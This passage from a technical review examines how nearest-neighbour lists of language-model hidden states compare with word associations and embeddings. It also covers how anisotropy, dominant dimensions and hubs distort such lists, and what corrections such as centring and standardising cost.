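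DeepSeek-V3 stores its hidden states in a 16-bit format that rounds values coarsely, which also created many ties. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni broke these ties at random, which avoids the shared ranks of the part-of-speech study but adds some noise.

To check what the similarities depend on, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's syntax twins. The meanings differ, so the average $S$ should mostly keep what the twins have in common. They then removed the part of the sentence vector $X$ that points in the same direction:

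$$X' = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{\lVert S \rVert^2}\,S .$$

For meaning, they replaced $S$ with the average of translations into six languages. Removing the syntax average made syntax twins much less similar, and removing the meaning average did the same to paraphrases. In the first and last layers, removing averages from unrelated sentences affected syntax twins less than removing the matching averages did. Removing the meaning average left syntactic similarity mostly unchanged, but removing the syntax average also made paraphrases less similar.

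Two further tests used the best layer for each task. In one, a linear classifier had to identify a sentence's template. In the other, the researchers checked whether the correct paraphrase was among the three sentences with the highest cosine similarity.

| Removed from the sentence vector | Correct template | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Syntax average | 10% | 90% |
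| Meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| Unrelated syntax average | 81% | 85% |
| Unrelated meaning average | 85% | 83% |

The template and paraphrase tests support a partial separation of syntax and meaning. Removing syntax made the neighbourhoods of paraphrases less alike, as measured by information imbalance, but made individual paraphrases slightly easier to find in the retrieval test. The results can differ because information imbalance compares how two sets of sentences are arranged, while the retrieval test compares each sentence directly with its paraphrase.

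These experiments changed vectors after the model had computed them and did not test the effect on its output. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, came closer to testing what models use. They compared pairs of sentences that differed only in having "and" or "that", such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" and "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". In five of six models, the sentences with "that" began to predict the neighbourhoods of those with "and" better than the reverse around the peak in intrinsic dimension.

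These scores were all low, mostly under 0.1, a value that Baroni and colleagues equate with 90% shared features. That conversion comes from the artificial data of Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, in which every component was independent and equally important. Hidden states may not have this structure, so the percentage is at best a rough guide.

Baroni and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. Skipping a layer tended to change more predictions for sentences with "that", and in four of the six models the number of unchanged predictions dipped clearly around the peak in intrinsic dimension. So the layers where the neighbourhoods diverge do affect the output. But skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so the test cannot show that the model relies on the arrangement of neighbours itself.

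## Language model neighbours and human word associations

Schiekiera and colleagues compared the neighbours of nouns in language models' hidden states with neighbour lists from other sources, including the models' own answers in word-association tasks. Psychologists use such tasks to infer how people organise word meanings, which they cannot observe directly. In an open language model, researchers can check the inference against the hidden states. The study tests whether a model's answers reveal its own hidden states. It had no human participants, so it does not test whether models associate words as people do.

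### Two association tasks

The researchers used eight models trained to follow instructions: Falcon3-10B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-7B and Rnj-1. The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and 28 to 42 layers. The vocabulary was 5,000 frequent English nouns.

In the forced-choice task, a model receives a cue noun and up to 16 candidates, and picks the two most closely related to the cue. For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and split them into 313 groups, so that each noun appeared as a candidate once. In the free-association task, the model gives five single-word associates of the cue, and the researchers ran this 126 times per cue. Each task produced a little over 600 usable answers per cue and model.

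For each task, the researchers counted how often each cue drew each response. They then gave more weight to responses that were unusually common for a cue. With $P(i,j)$ as the share of all answers that pair cue $i$ with response $j$, and $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ as the overall shares of that cue and that response, the weight is

$$\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}\right).$$

Each cue has a row of weights, and its nearest neighbours are the cues whose rows have the highest cosine with its own. Two nouns are neighbours if they draw similar responses, even if neither is ever a response to the other. For example, "dog" and "wolf" might be neighbours because both draw "howl", but being a common response to "dog" does not make "leash" its neighbour.

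A forced-choice row contains about 610 of the 4,999 possible responses, so most pairs of rows share some responses. In free association, a model gave only about 22 different words per cue on average, drawn from an open vocabulary, so many pairs of cues share no words and have a similarity of exactly zero.

### One vector per noun

The researchers extracted a vector for each noun at every layer in four ways. The "Averaged" method takes the mean of the noun's hidden states in 50 web sentences. The "Meaning" method uses the noun's hidden state in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" The third method places the noun in the forced-choice instructions, without the candidates, and the fourth places it in the free-association instructions. In the last three methods, the same text precedes every noun. The models use only earlier words, so any difference between two vectors must come from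 the nouns themselves.

### Overlap with five reference lists

The overlap score, NN@k, is the one Lin and Smith used for sentences. For noun $i$ at layer $\ell$,

$$\text{NN@}k = \frac{|N_k^{\ell}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{ref}}(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_k^{\ell}(i)$ contains the noun's $k$ nearest neighbours by hidden state and $N_k^{\text{ref}}(i)$ contains its $k$ nearest neighbours in a reference ranking. The researchers averaged the scores over nouns and models for values of $k$ from 5 to 200.

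Two of the five references come from the association tasks. The third uses FastText, which gives each word a single static vector. The fourth uses BERT's final layer, with each noun in the prompt "This is a …". The fifth, cross-model consensus, averages the similarities between nouns over all layers of the seven other language models.

Random lists from this vocabulary would share 0.1% of their entries at $k = 5$ and 4% at $k = 200$, according to the formula for chance overlap. The multiples of chance below are calculated from these figures. The last column gives the correlation between hidden-state and reference similarities over 500,000 pairs of nouns.

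| Reference | NN@5 | Multiple of chance | NN@200 | Multiple of chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model consensus | 51% | 510 | 56% | 14 | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 20% | 200 | 29% | 7 | 0.43 |
| Free association | 18% | 180 | under 18% | under 5 | 0.18 |
| BERT | 16% | 160 | 19% | 5 | 0.11 |
| FastText | 15% | 150 | 21% | 5 | 0.20 |

Of all the references, the hidden states match the consensus best at every neighbourhood size. The consensus has some advantages over the others because it comes from hidden states extracted with the same prompts or sentences, and because averaging over about 250 layers removes much of the noise in any single layer. The 51% is therefore agreement with an average of seven models, and agreement with any one of them could be lower.

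BERT's low score may partly reflect the choice of layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained linear probes on ten models to predict 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and the age at which people learn them. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model. A BERT list from a middle layer might match the hidden states better.

### Layers and extraction methods

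Overlap with the forced-choice lists peaked around layer 23 with the averaged vectors and typically between layers 8 and 12 with the three prompts. The correlations also peaked later with averaged vectors, about 72% of the way through the network compared with about 30% with the prompts. The paper also reports a peak at layer 42 for averaged vectors, but only Gemma has that many layers. Gemma also produced the study's highest forced-choice correlation, so the peak may be weak evidence about the other models.

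The task prompts match forced choice best on both overlap and correlation, with an NN@200 of about 30% and a correlation of 0.46. But the "Meaning" prompt gives the lowest overlap, 26%, while averaged vectors give the lowest correlation, 0.35. Schiekiera and colleagues' statement that the extraction methods affect both measures in the same way is therefore only partly true. The correlation covers all pairs of nouns, most of them unrelated, whereas overlap depends only on each noun's nearest neighbours. Averaging over sentences may disturb the distances between unrelated nouns more than those between close neighbours.

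Tikhomirova and Wulff found that averaged vectors consistently predicted word properties better than vectors from the same "Meaning" question did. These properties mostly come from human ratings and behaviour, yet averaging was the extraction method with the weakest correlation to forced choice. Neither result shows that one method is better in general.

### How the reference and $k$ change the verdict

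Free association is the third-best match at $k = 5$, ahead of BERT and FastText, but the worst at $k = 200$. The sparse rows probably explain this. After the nouns that share a response with the cue run out, the remaining nouns tie at zero, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule fills the rest of the list.

Forced choice has the opposite weakness, because each pair of nouns appears only once. A synonym and a loosely related noun therefore both count as a single pick. The rows contain hundreds of these picks, so they are better suited to grouping nouns by topic than to finding the closest synonym.

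The paper prints no neighbour lists, so the following ones for "violin" are invented.

| Rank | Hidden state | FastText | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | viola | cello | orchestra |
| 2 | cello | viola | piano |
| 3 | fiddle | violinist | concert |
| 4 | piano | fiddle | cello |
| 5 | orchestra | guitar | musician |
| 6 | flute | violet | flute |
| 7 | concert | bow | viola |
| 8 | musician | string | guitar |

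At $k = 3$, the hidden state shares two of three neighbours with FastText and none with forced choice. At $k = 8$, it shares three of eight with FastText and seven of eight with forced choice. A small $k$ tests whether two rankings agree on the closest words, here other string instruments, while a large $k$ tests whether they agree on the topic of music. The hidden state is the same in all four comparisons, so each score measures agreement with one list at one $k$, not a percentage of the information in the hidden state.

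Part of the rise with $k$ in the real scores is due to chance. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, correct for this by computing

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s-c}{1-c},$$

where $s$ is the observed overlap and $c$ is the chance level. Applied to the averages for nouns, the correction leaves BERT at about 16% for both sizes, so its apparent improvement disappears. Forced choice still rises, from 20% to 26%.

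*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares the words that people and Pythia language models used to complete unfinished sentences. The neighbourhoods overlapped by 48.7% for completions from a model with 70 million parameters and 49.8% for one with 2.8 billion. Overlap reached 66% for the top neighbour alone. The vectors for both people's and models' completions came from Pythia-2.8B, which probably raised the overlap, so these scores are not comparable with the 20% for forced choice.

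The models' own associations also cannot replace human ones. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which people's responses were considerably more diverse than those of language models.

### Mutual overlap between models

When both neighbour lists come from models, researchers usually call the score mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For $m$ items and models $A$ and $B$, it is

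$$\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)| .$$

Mutual overlap is calculated in the same way as NN@k averaged over nouns. Both lists have $k$ entries, so swapping them doesn't change either result. The two measures differ in interpretation, because mutual overlap treats neither model as the reference.

Researchers have used this score, computed on 1,024 captioned images with $k = 10$, to argue that vision and language models converge on a shared representation of the world. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool to 15 million pairs, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Both models may match a picture of a car with the same neighbour in a small pool because it contains only one other car. With more cars to choose from, the vision model may match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches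 its caption with one about the same make.

This fall can be missed when results are given as multiples of chance. The 13.5% is about 14 times chance, and the 0.8% is about 12,000 times chance, because chance falls to ten in 15 million. The 200-fold figure for forced choice at $k = 5$ therefore rules out coincidence but doesn't indicate close agreement, because four of the five neighbours still differ on average.

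Shi and colleagues treat the ratio $k/m$ as the scale of the comparison, with smaller ratios testing finer distinctions. In some of their experiments, overlap stayed nearly stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the pool. In the noun study, $k = 5$ covers the nearest 0.1% of the vocabulary and $k = 200$ the nearest 4%. With 50,000 nouns, $k = 50$ would be closer to the study's $k = 5$ because it would also cover 0.1%, although the added nouns would be rarer and might behave differently.

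Two sets of hidden states can have high mutual overlap but encode information along different directions. Doshi and colleagues trained transformers on pairs of artificial languages with shared underlying structure. When the training data contained no mixed-language sentences, a sentence and its translation still had similar neighbourhoods, but a probe trained on one language worked poorly on the other.

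### Inferring hidden states from answers

Schiekiera and colleagues conclude that carefully designed tasks can recover meaningful internal structure from a model's outputs alone, and that forced choice does this far better than free association. They suggest using the method on closed models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot inspect.

They note that the correlation with the hidden states is 0.43 for forced choice and 0.74 for the consensus, a ratio of about 58%. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variance explained, roughly 18% for forced choice and 55% for the consensus, so forced choice explains about one third as much variance as the consensus. The 58% ratio therefore does not mean that forced choice recovers 58% of the structure.

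Other models share much of what forced choice reveals. The researchers predicted the similarities between held-out nouns from FastText, BERT and the consensus, then added the association data. Forced choice increased the explained variance by 2.2 percentage points on average, and free association by 0.2. When the researchers did not first subtract the vocabulary's average vector, the gain from forced choice was only 0.4 points.

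Forced-choice answers differ clearly between models. A classifier identified which of the eight models had produced a noun's forced-choice profile with 99.96% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% by chance. However, models whose hidden states had the same neighbours could still give different answers if they differed in how they choose among loosely related candidates.

Two networks can also compute the same outputs but have different nearest neighbours among their hidden states. In the toy language, suppose the next layer is linear. Multiplying the second coordinate of every hidden state by ten and dividing the corresponding weights by ten leaves every output unchanged, but changes the nearest neighbour of "wug" from "zib" to "dax". Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function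 with almost arbitrary hidden states.

Training can remove much of this freedom. Among the networks that Braun and colleagues studied, those with the smallest possible weights all had the same similarities between hidden states. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) likewise finds that two networks had nearly identical similarities when they started from small random weights, but different ones when the starting weights were large. The correlations in eight open models suggest that ordinary training leaves some link between answers and hidden states, but a closed model with an unusual training history may not have one.

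The study covers only frequent English nouns, and even among these the forced-choice correlation drops from 0.47 for the most frequent third to 0.37 for the least frequent. The hidden states come from prompts without the candidate words, so they are not the states that produced the model's choices. Schiekiera and colleagues propose changing specific activations and checking whether the associations change as predicted, which would test whether the hidden structure produces the answers.

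## How dominant dimensions and hubs distort neighbour lists

Rescaling one coordinate can change a word's nearest neighbours without changing a network's output. In trained language models, a few coordinates are much larger or more variable than the rest, and some vectors appear in the neighbour lists of thousands of others. Either problem can fill a list with words barely related to the word under study.

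### Cosine similarity between random words

If hidden states were spread evenly across all directions, the cosine similarity between those of two random words would average about zero. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average in every layer of ELMo, a recurrent network with two hidden layers, and of BERT and GPT-2, transformers with 12 hidden layers each. The average was above zero everywhere except in ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this tendency of vectors to point in similar directions anisotropy.

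Anisotropy changes what a given cosine similarity means. If random words have an average similarity of zero, a similarity of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" suggests that context has little effect on the word's vector. But if the average is 0.99, the two occurrences are less similar than random words usually are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average at each layer. After this adjustment, occurrences of the same word became less similar in higher layers of all three models.

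Subtracting a baseline lowers all the similarities by the same amount, so it leaves every neighbour list unchanged. But the shared component that produces the high average can change the order of neighbours. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. Without the shared first coordinate they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. A third vector, (10, 3, 0), has a cosine of 0.98 with (10, 1, 0), so it ranks below (10, 0, 1) as a neighbour of (10, 1, 0). Without the first coordinate, its cosine with that vector is 1, and it ranks first.

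| Compared with (10, 1, 0) | Cosine, all coordinates | Cosine without the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 1) | 0.990 | 0 |
| (10, 3, 0) | 0.982 | 1 |

The nearest neighbour changes because a large shared coordinate makes cosine behave almost like Euclidean distance in the remaining coordinates. In those coordinates, (1, 0) is closer to (0, 1), at a distance of 1.41, than to (3, 0), at a distance of 2.

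Extreme anisotropy also makes neighbours hard to rank because their similarities are nearly equal. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.9999 between raw states of Mamba-130M, a recurrent language model, compared with about 0.99 for averaged BERT vectors. The corresponding angles are 0.8 and 8 degrees. The common 16-bit number format bfloat16 has no values between 0.9961 and 1, so rounding to it would make many of the similarities tie.

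### The dimensions behind the similarity

A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so it is possible to calculate how much each dimension adds. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, defined the contribution of dimension $i$ as

$$\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

and averaged it over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They did this for four transformers with 768 dimensions and for two sets of static word vectors. They then removed the dimensions with the largest contributions and computed the squared correlation, $r^2$, between the old and new similarities. An $r^2$ near 0 means that the similarities depended almost entirely on the dimensions they had removed.

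| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from largest dimension | $r^2$, one removed | $r^2$, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | over 99% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| GloVe (static) | 0.104 | 11% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

A dimension can dominate in two ways. If its value is large but nearly constant, it raises all similarities and affects their order only indirectly, as in the example above. If its value varies widely, it can reorder neighbours even when its average is zero. The largest dimension in GPT-2 seems to be mostly constant, since removing it alone leaves an $r^2$ of 0.819, but in BERT a single dimension accounts for most of the variation.

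The $r^2$ values describe random pairs, but a neighbour list contains unusually close ones, so the values do not show how many of a word's ten neighbours would change.

Dominant dimensions are more of a problem when they affect cosine similarity more than they affect the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel measured the effect on predictions by setting one dimension at a time to zero. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

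The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two first-position tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions. Because of this extreme positional bias, the nearest neighbours of a first token would probably be other first tokens, regardless of the words.

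### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds anisotropy in transformers for images and audio, so the statistics of language cannot be the only cause. It also examines untrained layers and links anisotropy to how sharply attention concentrates on a few positions.

The main rival explanation is that frequent tokens dominate training and push the vectors of rare tokens in a common direction. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed the input embeddings of eight models through training. In the next-word models, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from that position. In two masked-word models, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. The researchers suggest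 that the different training task and a more even mix of languages may explain the weaker pattern. Frequency affects how embeddings move in the next-word models, but this measurement alone does not show that frequency makes hidden states anisotropic.

Bernas and colleagues also found that training updates were unusually strong along a small set of directions derived from the models' activations. Repeated updates could amplify these directions, so anisotropy could come from learning as well as from architecture.

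Training settings also affect how strongly a few directions dominate, at least in the output matrix. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small transformers for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. Their main measure was the output matrix's effective rank, which is low when a few directions dominate. It depended strongly on batch size and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The final-layer hidden states varied much less. This is consistent with architecture determining the geometry of hidden states, but the models also shared a training corpus, which could have the same effect.

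Architecture does not determine how anisotropic a model's embedding table is. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent large models and finds about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic one. ELMo and Mamba, which are not transformers and have no self-attention, are also anisotropic, so self-attention looks like one source among several. Researchers therefore have to measure anisotropy in each model and layer.

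Opinions differ on whether unevenly spread vectors harm the models themselves. *Shrink the longest* (2025) treats evenly spread vectors as desirable for both similarity tasks and training. Kulkarni and colleagues found that none of their geometric measures reliably predicted performance. A neighbour list can mislead either way, because its accuracy depends on the distance measure and not on how well the model predicts text.

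### Vectors that appear on too many lists

A neighbour list can also be uninformative because its members appear on almost all the other lists. The $k$-occurrence of a vector $x$, written $N_k(x)$, is the number of other vectors that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. $N$ vectors produce $N$ lists of $k$ neighbours each, so the average count is always $k$. In the toy language's hidden-state lists with $k = 2$, "wug", "dax" and "zib" each appear three times and the other words once.

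Researchers usually measure the imbalance by skewness,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \left(\frac{N_k(x)-k}{\sigma}\right)^3 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the counts. It is 0 when the counts are symmetric around $k$ and large when a few vectors have very high counts. Those vectors are hubs.

Suppose a pool has 10,000 words with one vector each, and $k = 10$. If ten hubs each appear on 5,000 lists, they take up half of the 100,000 places on the lists. An average list then has only five places left for other words.

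Hubs can raise or lower embedding coverage. If each hidden-state list meets the embedding list of a randomly chosen word, the expected coverage is

$$\frac{1}{kN^2}\sum_w N_k^H(w)\,N_k^E(w) ,$$

where the two counts come from the hidden-state lists and the embedding lists. With no hubs, this is $k/N$, or 0.1% here. If the same ten words are hubs in both spaces, it is 25%, although the pairing is random. If they are hubs only among the hidden states, they take up places that could have gone to the embedding's neighbours, and coverage falls.

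### Why high dimension produces hubs

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) generated sets of 10,000 random points and, for each point, counted how many others had it among their five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance.

| Dimensions | Skew, uniform data | Skew, normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

The hubs were points close to the average of the data. With $m$ as that average, the mean squared distance from $x$ to all points in the pool is

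$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_y \lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x-m\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_y \lVert y-m\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every $x$, so a point near the average is closer to the others overall. This is true in any number of dimensions, but in three dimensions it has little effect on neighbour lists, because points in every region have close neighbours of their own. In many dimensions, nearly all points lie at similar distances from one another, so a point that is slightly closer to the others can appear on many lists. Radovanović and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, this advantage grows with dimension.

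Hub formation depends more on the data's intrinsic dimension than on its number of coordinates. Across 50 real datasets, the skew in how often points appeared in neighbour lists had a rank correlation of 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates. In clustered data, hubs tended to lie near the centres of clusters. In the language models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states was in the tens and peaked in the middle layers. Hubs could therefore be more common in those layers, though other properties also change from layer to layer.

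Cosine distance on normally distributed data with an average of zero was an exception and produced no marked skew. The equation above suggests this is because vectors of length 1 whose average is zero all have the same mean squared distance to the pool, which gives none of them an advantage in appearing in neighbour lists.

### Hubs in language models

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five next-word models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 50,000 contexts of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three text collections. They set $k = 10$ and called a vector a hub if it appeared on at least 100 neighbour lists.

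They first examined the comparison that the models themselves compute, treating the ten most probable next tokens as the neighbours of a context. The skew was above 40 in every model, and each model had at least one token that appeared on more than 10,000 lists. The top hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break.

Pythia's frequent predictions were adapted to the type of text. The counts for these hubs had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequency in the collection that supplied the contexts, but only 0.25 with frequency in a collection of books. The hubs were not errors, since the model's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub, compared with 28% for other tokens. A LogitLens list from a final-layer state may therefore include "the" because it is a likely next word, even though it doesn't describe the current one.

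Nielsen and colleagues got different results when they compared contexts with each other (using final-layer states) or vocabulary entries with each other (using rows of the output matrix). The context results below come from a sample of the Pile.

| Comparison | Model | Skew, Euclidean | Highest count, Euclidean | Skew, cosine | Highest count, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts | Pythia | 12.4 | 887 | 6.2 | 455 |
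| Contexts | OLMo | 3.6 | 220 | 3.6 | 220 |
| Contexts | OPT | 11.0 | 700 | 11.0 | 707 |
| Contexts | Llama | 4.1 | 279 | 3.1 | 164 |
| Vocabulary | Pythia | 28.1 | 7,010 | 15.6 | 480 |
| Vocabulary | OLMo | 48.5 | 16,758 | 2.9 | 153 |
| Vocabulary | OPT | 133.8 | 49,567 | 187.7 | 17,868 |
| Vocabulary | Llama | 120.0 | 75,630 | 51.8 | 9,633 |

The table omits the fifth model, Mistral, because its printed context skew of 70.7 by cosine is impossible given the hub counts printed beside it.

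The context hubs appeared mainly on the lists of contexts with unrelated meanings. The vocabulary hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces and padding symbols, and their counts did not correlate with frequency. When neighbours were ranked by Euclidean distance, one entry in OPT's vocabulary of about 50,000 appeared on nearly every list. Switching to cosine nearly eliminated the vocabulary hubs in OLMo but reduced them much less in OPT.

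Nielsen and colleagues expect input embeddings to behave like the output matrix. If so, junk tokens could fill the embedding lists that coverage scores rely on. A restricted pool, such as the 5,000 nouns that Schiekiera and colleagues used, avoids this particular problem because it contains no padding symbols.

High dimension alone does not explain the context hubs. Early in Pythia's training, the same contexts had a skew of only 1.5 and no hubs, although the hidden states had as many dimensions as at the end.

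### Word frequency and cosine similarity

Frequency can affect neighbour lists even without hubs, by placing equally common words close together. The clearest evidence is about static embeddings. Timkey and van Schijndel cite a 2015 study by Schnabel and colleagues, which found that these embeddings encode considerable information about word frequency and that this biases cosine similarity. *Kronecker Embeddings* cites a 2018 finding by Mu and Viswanath that word embeddings share a large average vector and a few leading directions, which encode frequency more than meaning.

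If embeddings and hidden states both had a direction correlated with word frequency, this would raise embedding coverage. This is another reason to estimate chance overlap from words of similar frequency.

There is less direct evidence for hidden states, and frequency may affect them differently. Ethayarajh found that occurrences of the same very common word, such as "the", "of" or "to", were among the least similar to each other, so their neighbours may reflect context more than shared frequency. Earlier studies cited by Bernas and colleagues also found that frequent tokens had shorter embeddings. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but some corrections make length affect the result.

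### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts the average vector of the pool from every vector. It assumes the average contains nothing of interest. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences, then tested corrections by comparing cosine similarities with people's similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Centring improved the match in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions still varied widely.

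Centring can also create similarities. In a pool whose average is (10, 0, 0), the short vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0. After centring they become (−10, 1, 0) and (−10, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.99. If frequent words have short embeddings, centring could therefore group them together even when their meanings are unrelated. In very small pools, centring has the opposite effect. If a pool contains only two different vectors, centring makes them exact opposites, however similar they were.

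Subtracting the averages of smaller groups carries a similar risk. In their study of syntax twins, Acevedo and colleagues found that subtracting a group's average from each vector, instead of removing only the vector's component along that average, could introduce spurious signals.

Standardising goes a step further than centring and divides each dimension by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} .$$

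In the tests against human ratings, it was the most successful correction and improved on the original vectors in all but BERT's early layers. It gives every dimension equal weight, so it amplifies dimensions that contain only slight noise. The result also depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the vectors first would give different neighbours.

Standardising can remove the effect a study is trying to measure. In the earlier example with "is" and "are", one coordinate identified the word and the other the context, and their relative sizes changed between layers. Standardising would give the coordinates equal weight at every layer. This would correct the false impression that word identity had disappeared, but it would also remove the evidence that context had come to dominate the distances.

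Another method, which Mu and Viswanath named all-but-the-top, centres the vectors and removes the few directions along which they vary most. They suggested removing about one direction per hundred dimensions, or seven for a model with 768. Unlike standardising, this does not depend on the choice of axes. However, Bernas and colleagues note that syntax can occupy prominent directions, so removing them could erase the grammatical similarity that Ghader and Monz were looking for.

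The number of directions removed also matters. Timkey and van Schijndel found that RoBERTa's final layer matched human ratings poorly when they removed seven directions and better when they removed only one. For GPT-2's final layer, no number produced a significant improvement. They also tried replacing the values in each vector with their ranks, which limits the influence of very large values and doesn't require an average from a corpus. This improved every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising or all-but-the-top.

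Local rescaling targets hubs more directly. One of the methods that Nielsen and colleagues list, cross-domain similarity local scaling, replaces the cosine with

$$2\cos(x,y) - r(x) - r(y) ,$$

where, within a single pool, $r$ is a vector's average cosine with its own $k$ nearest neighbours. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.80 with $x$ and an $r$ of 0.78, while another word has a cosine of 0.75 and an $r$ of 0.60. Leaving out $r(x)$, which is the same for both, the hub scores 0.82 and the other word 0.90, so the hub loses its lead.

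The correction assumes that closeness to many vectors is a fault. But a word with many true synonyms also has a high $r$ and may lose its place on their lists. In next-word prediction, the correction would penalise frequent tokens even though the models' predictions of them were justified. Nielsen and colleagues therefore recommend reducing hubs when comparing contexts or vocabulary entries, but not in the prediction step.

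Another way to avoid hubs is to count every vector within a fixed distance as a neighbour. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not arise in that design. But the lists then differ in length, some may be empty, and the coverage scores would need a new definition.

### A case where standardising changed little

Dominant dimensions do not affect every measurement. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words that can belong to two classes, such as "walk" as a noun or a verb. They averaged the hidden states of word $i$ in class $c$ and split the average into parts:

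$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c) .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is the effect of the word, $\beta$ is the effect of the class, and $\gamma$ is the interaction between the two. They first divided each dimension by its standard deviation, then repeated the measurements without this scaling. The results below are for nouns and verbs in the deepest layer of the largest model from each of two families.

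| Measurement | BabyLM 1.3B, standardised | BabyLM 1.3B, raw | Pythia 1.4B, standardised | Pythia 1.4B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction share | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| Class share | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.124 |
| Overlap of word and class parts | 0.0035 | 0.0036 | 0.0055 | 0.0234 |

The interaction, the study's main interest, changed by no more than 0.004 in any of the six models. One reason may be that the method subtracts the overall average, so a large but constant dimension contributes nothing. A highly variable dimension can still affect other measurements, and in Pythia 1.4B the overlap between the word and class parts was four times as high without standardising. None of these measurements ranks neighbours, so they cannot show whether neighbour lists would have stayed the same.

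### Checks to report

A study of neighbour lists should report the cosine similarity of random pairs drawn from the layer and pool used for those lists. This similarity can vary with the sample. For GPT-2's last layer, Timkey and van Schijndel's average of 0.885 is noticeably below the near-perfect similarity that Ethayarajh found with different text. It also helps to report the spread of the similarities and the share that comes from the largest dimensions, because an average near zero does not rule out a highly variable dimension.

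The report should next give the skew of the $k$-occurrence counts, separately for hidden states and embeddings. Listing the most frequent neighbours takes little space and helps readers judge the skew. Padding symbols at the top of the list suggest a faulty pool, but "the" may reasonably appear there in a study of next-word prediction.

Finally, the study should give its main result before and after at least one correction, with the chance level recalculated for each version. If coverage rose from 18% to 35% after standardising, the original score would have depended heavily on the scale of the dimensions. The higher score would not necessarily be the right one, because standardising gives all dimensions equal weight, which may not be justified. Ghader and Monz report none of these checks for their translation encoders, so a few large dimensions or a set of hubs could account for part of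 the gap between 18% and 37%.

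## Reading image and speech tokens through their nearest words

Image patches have no embedding neighbours to compare with, but a researcher can find the nearest text vectors and read off their words. Krojer and colleagues developed LatentLens, which searches the hidden states of words in captions instead of the vocabulary. It found fitting words for many more patches than earlier methods did. The size of the improvement depends on what counts as fitting and, in some models, on hubs, which are vectors that appear on most neighbour lists regardless of content.

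### How a patch enters the model

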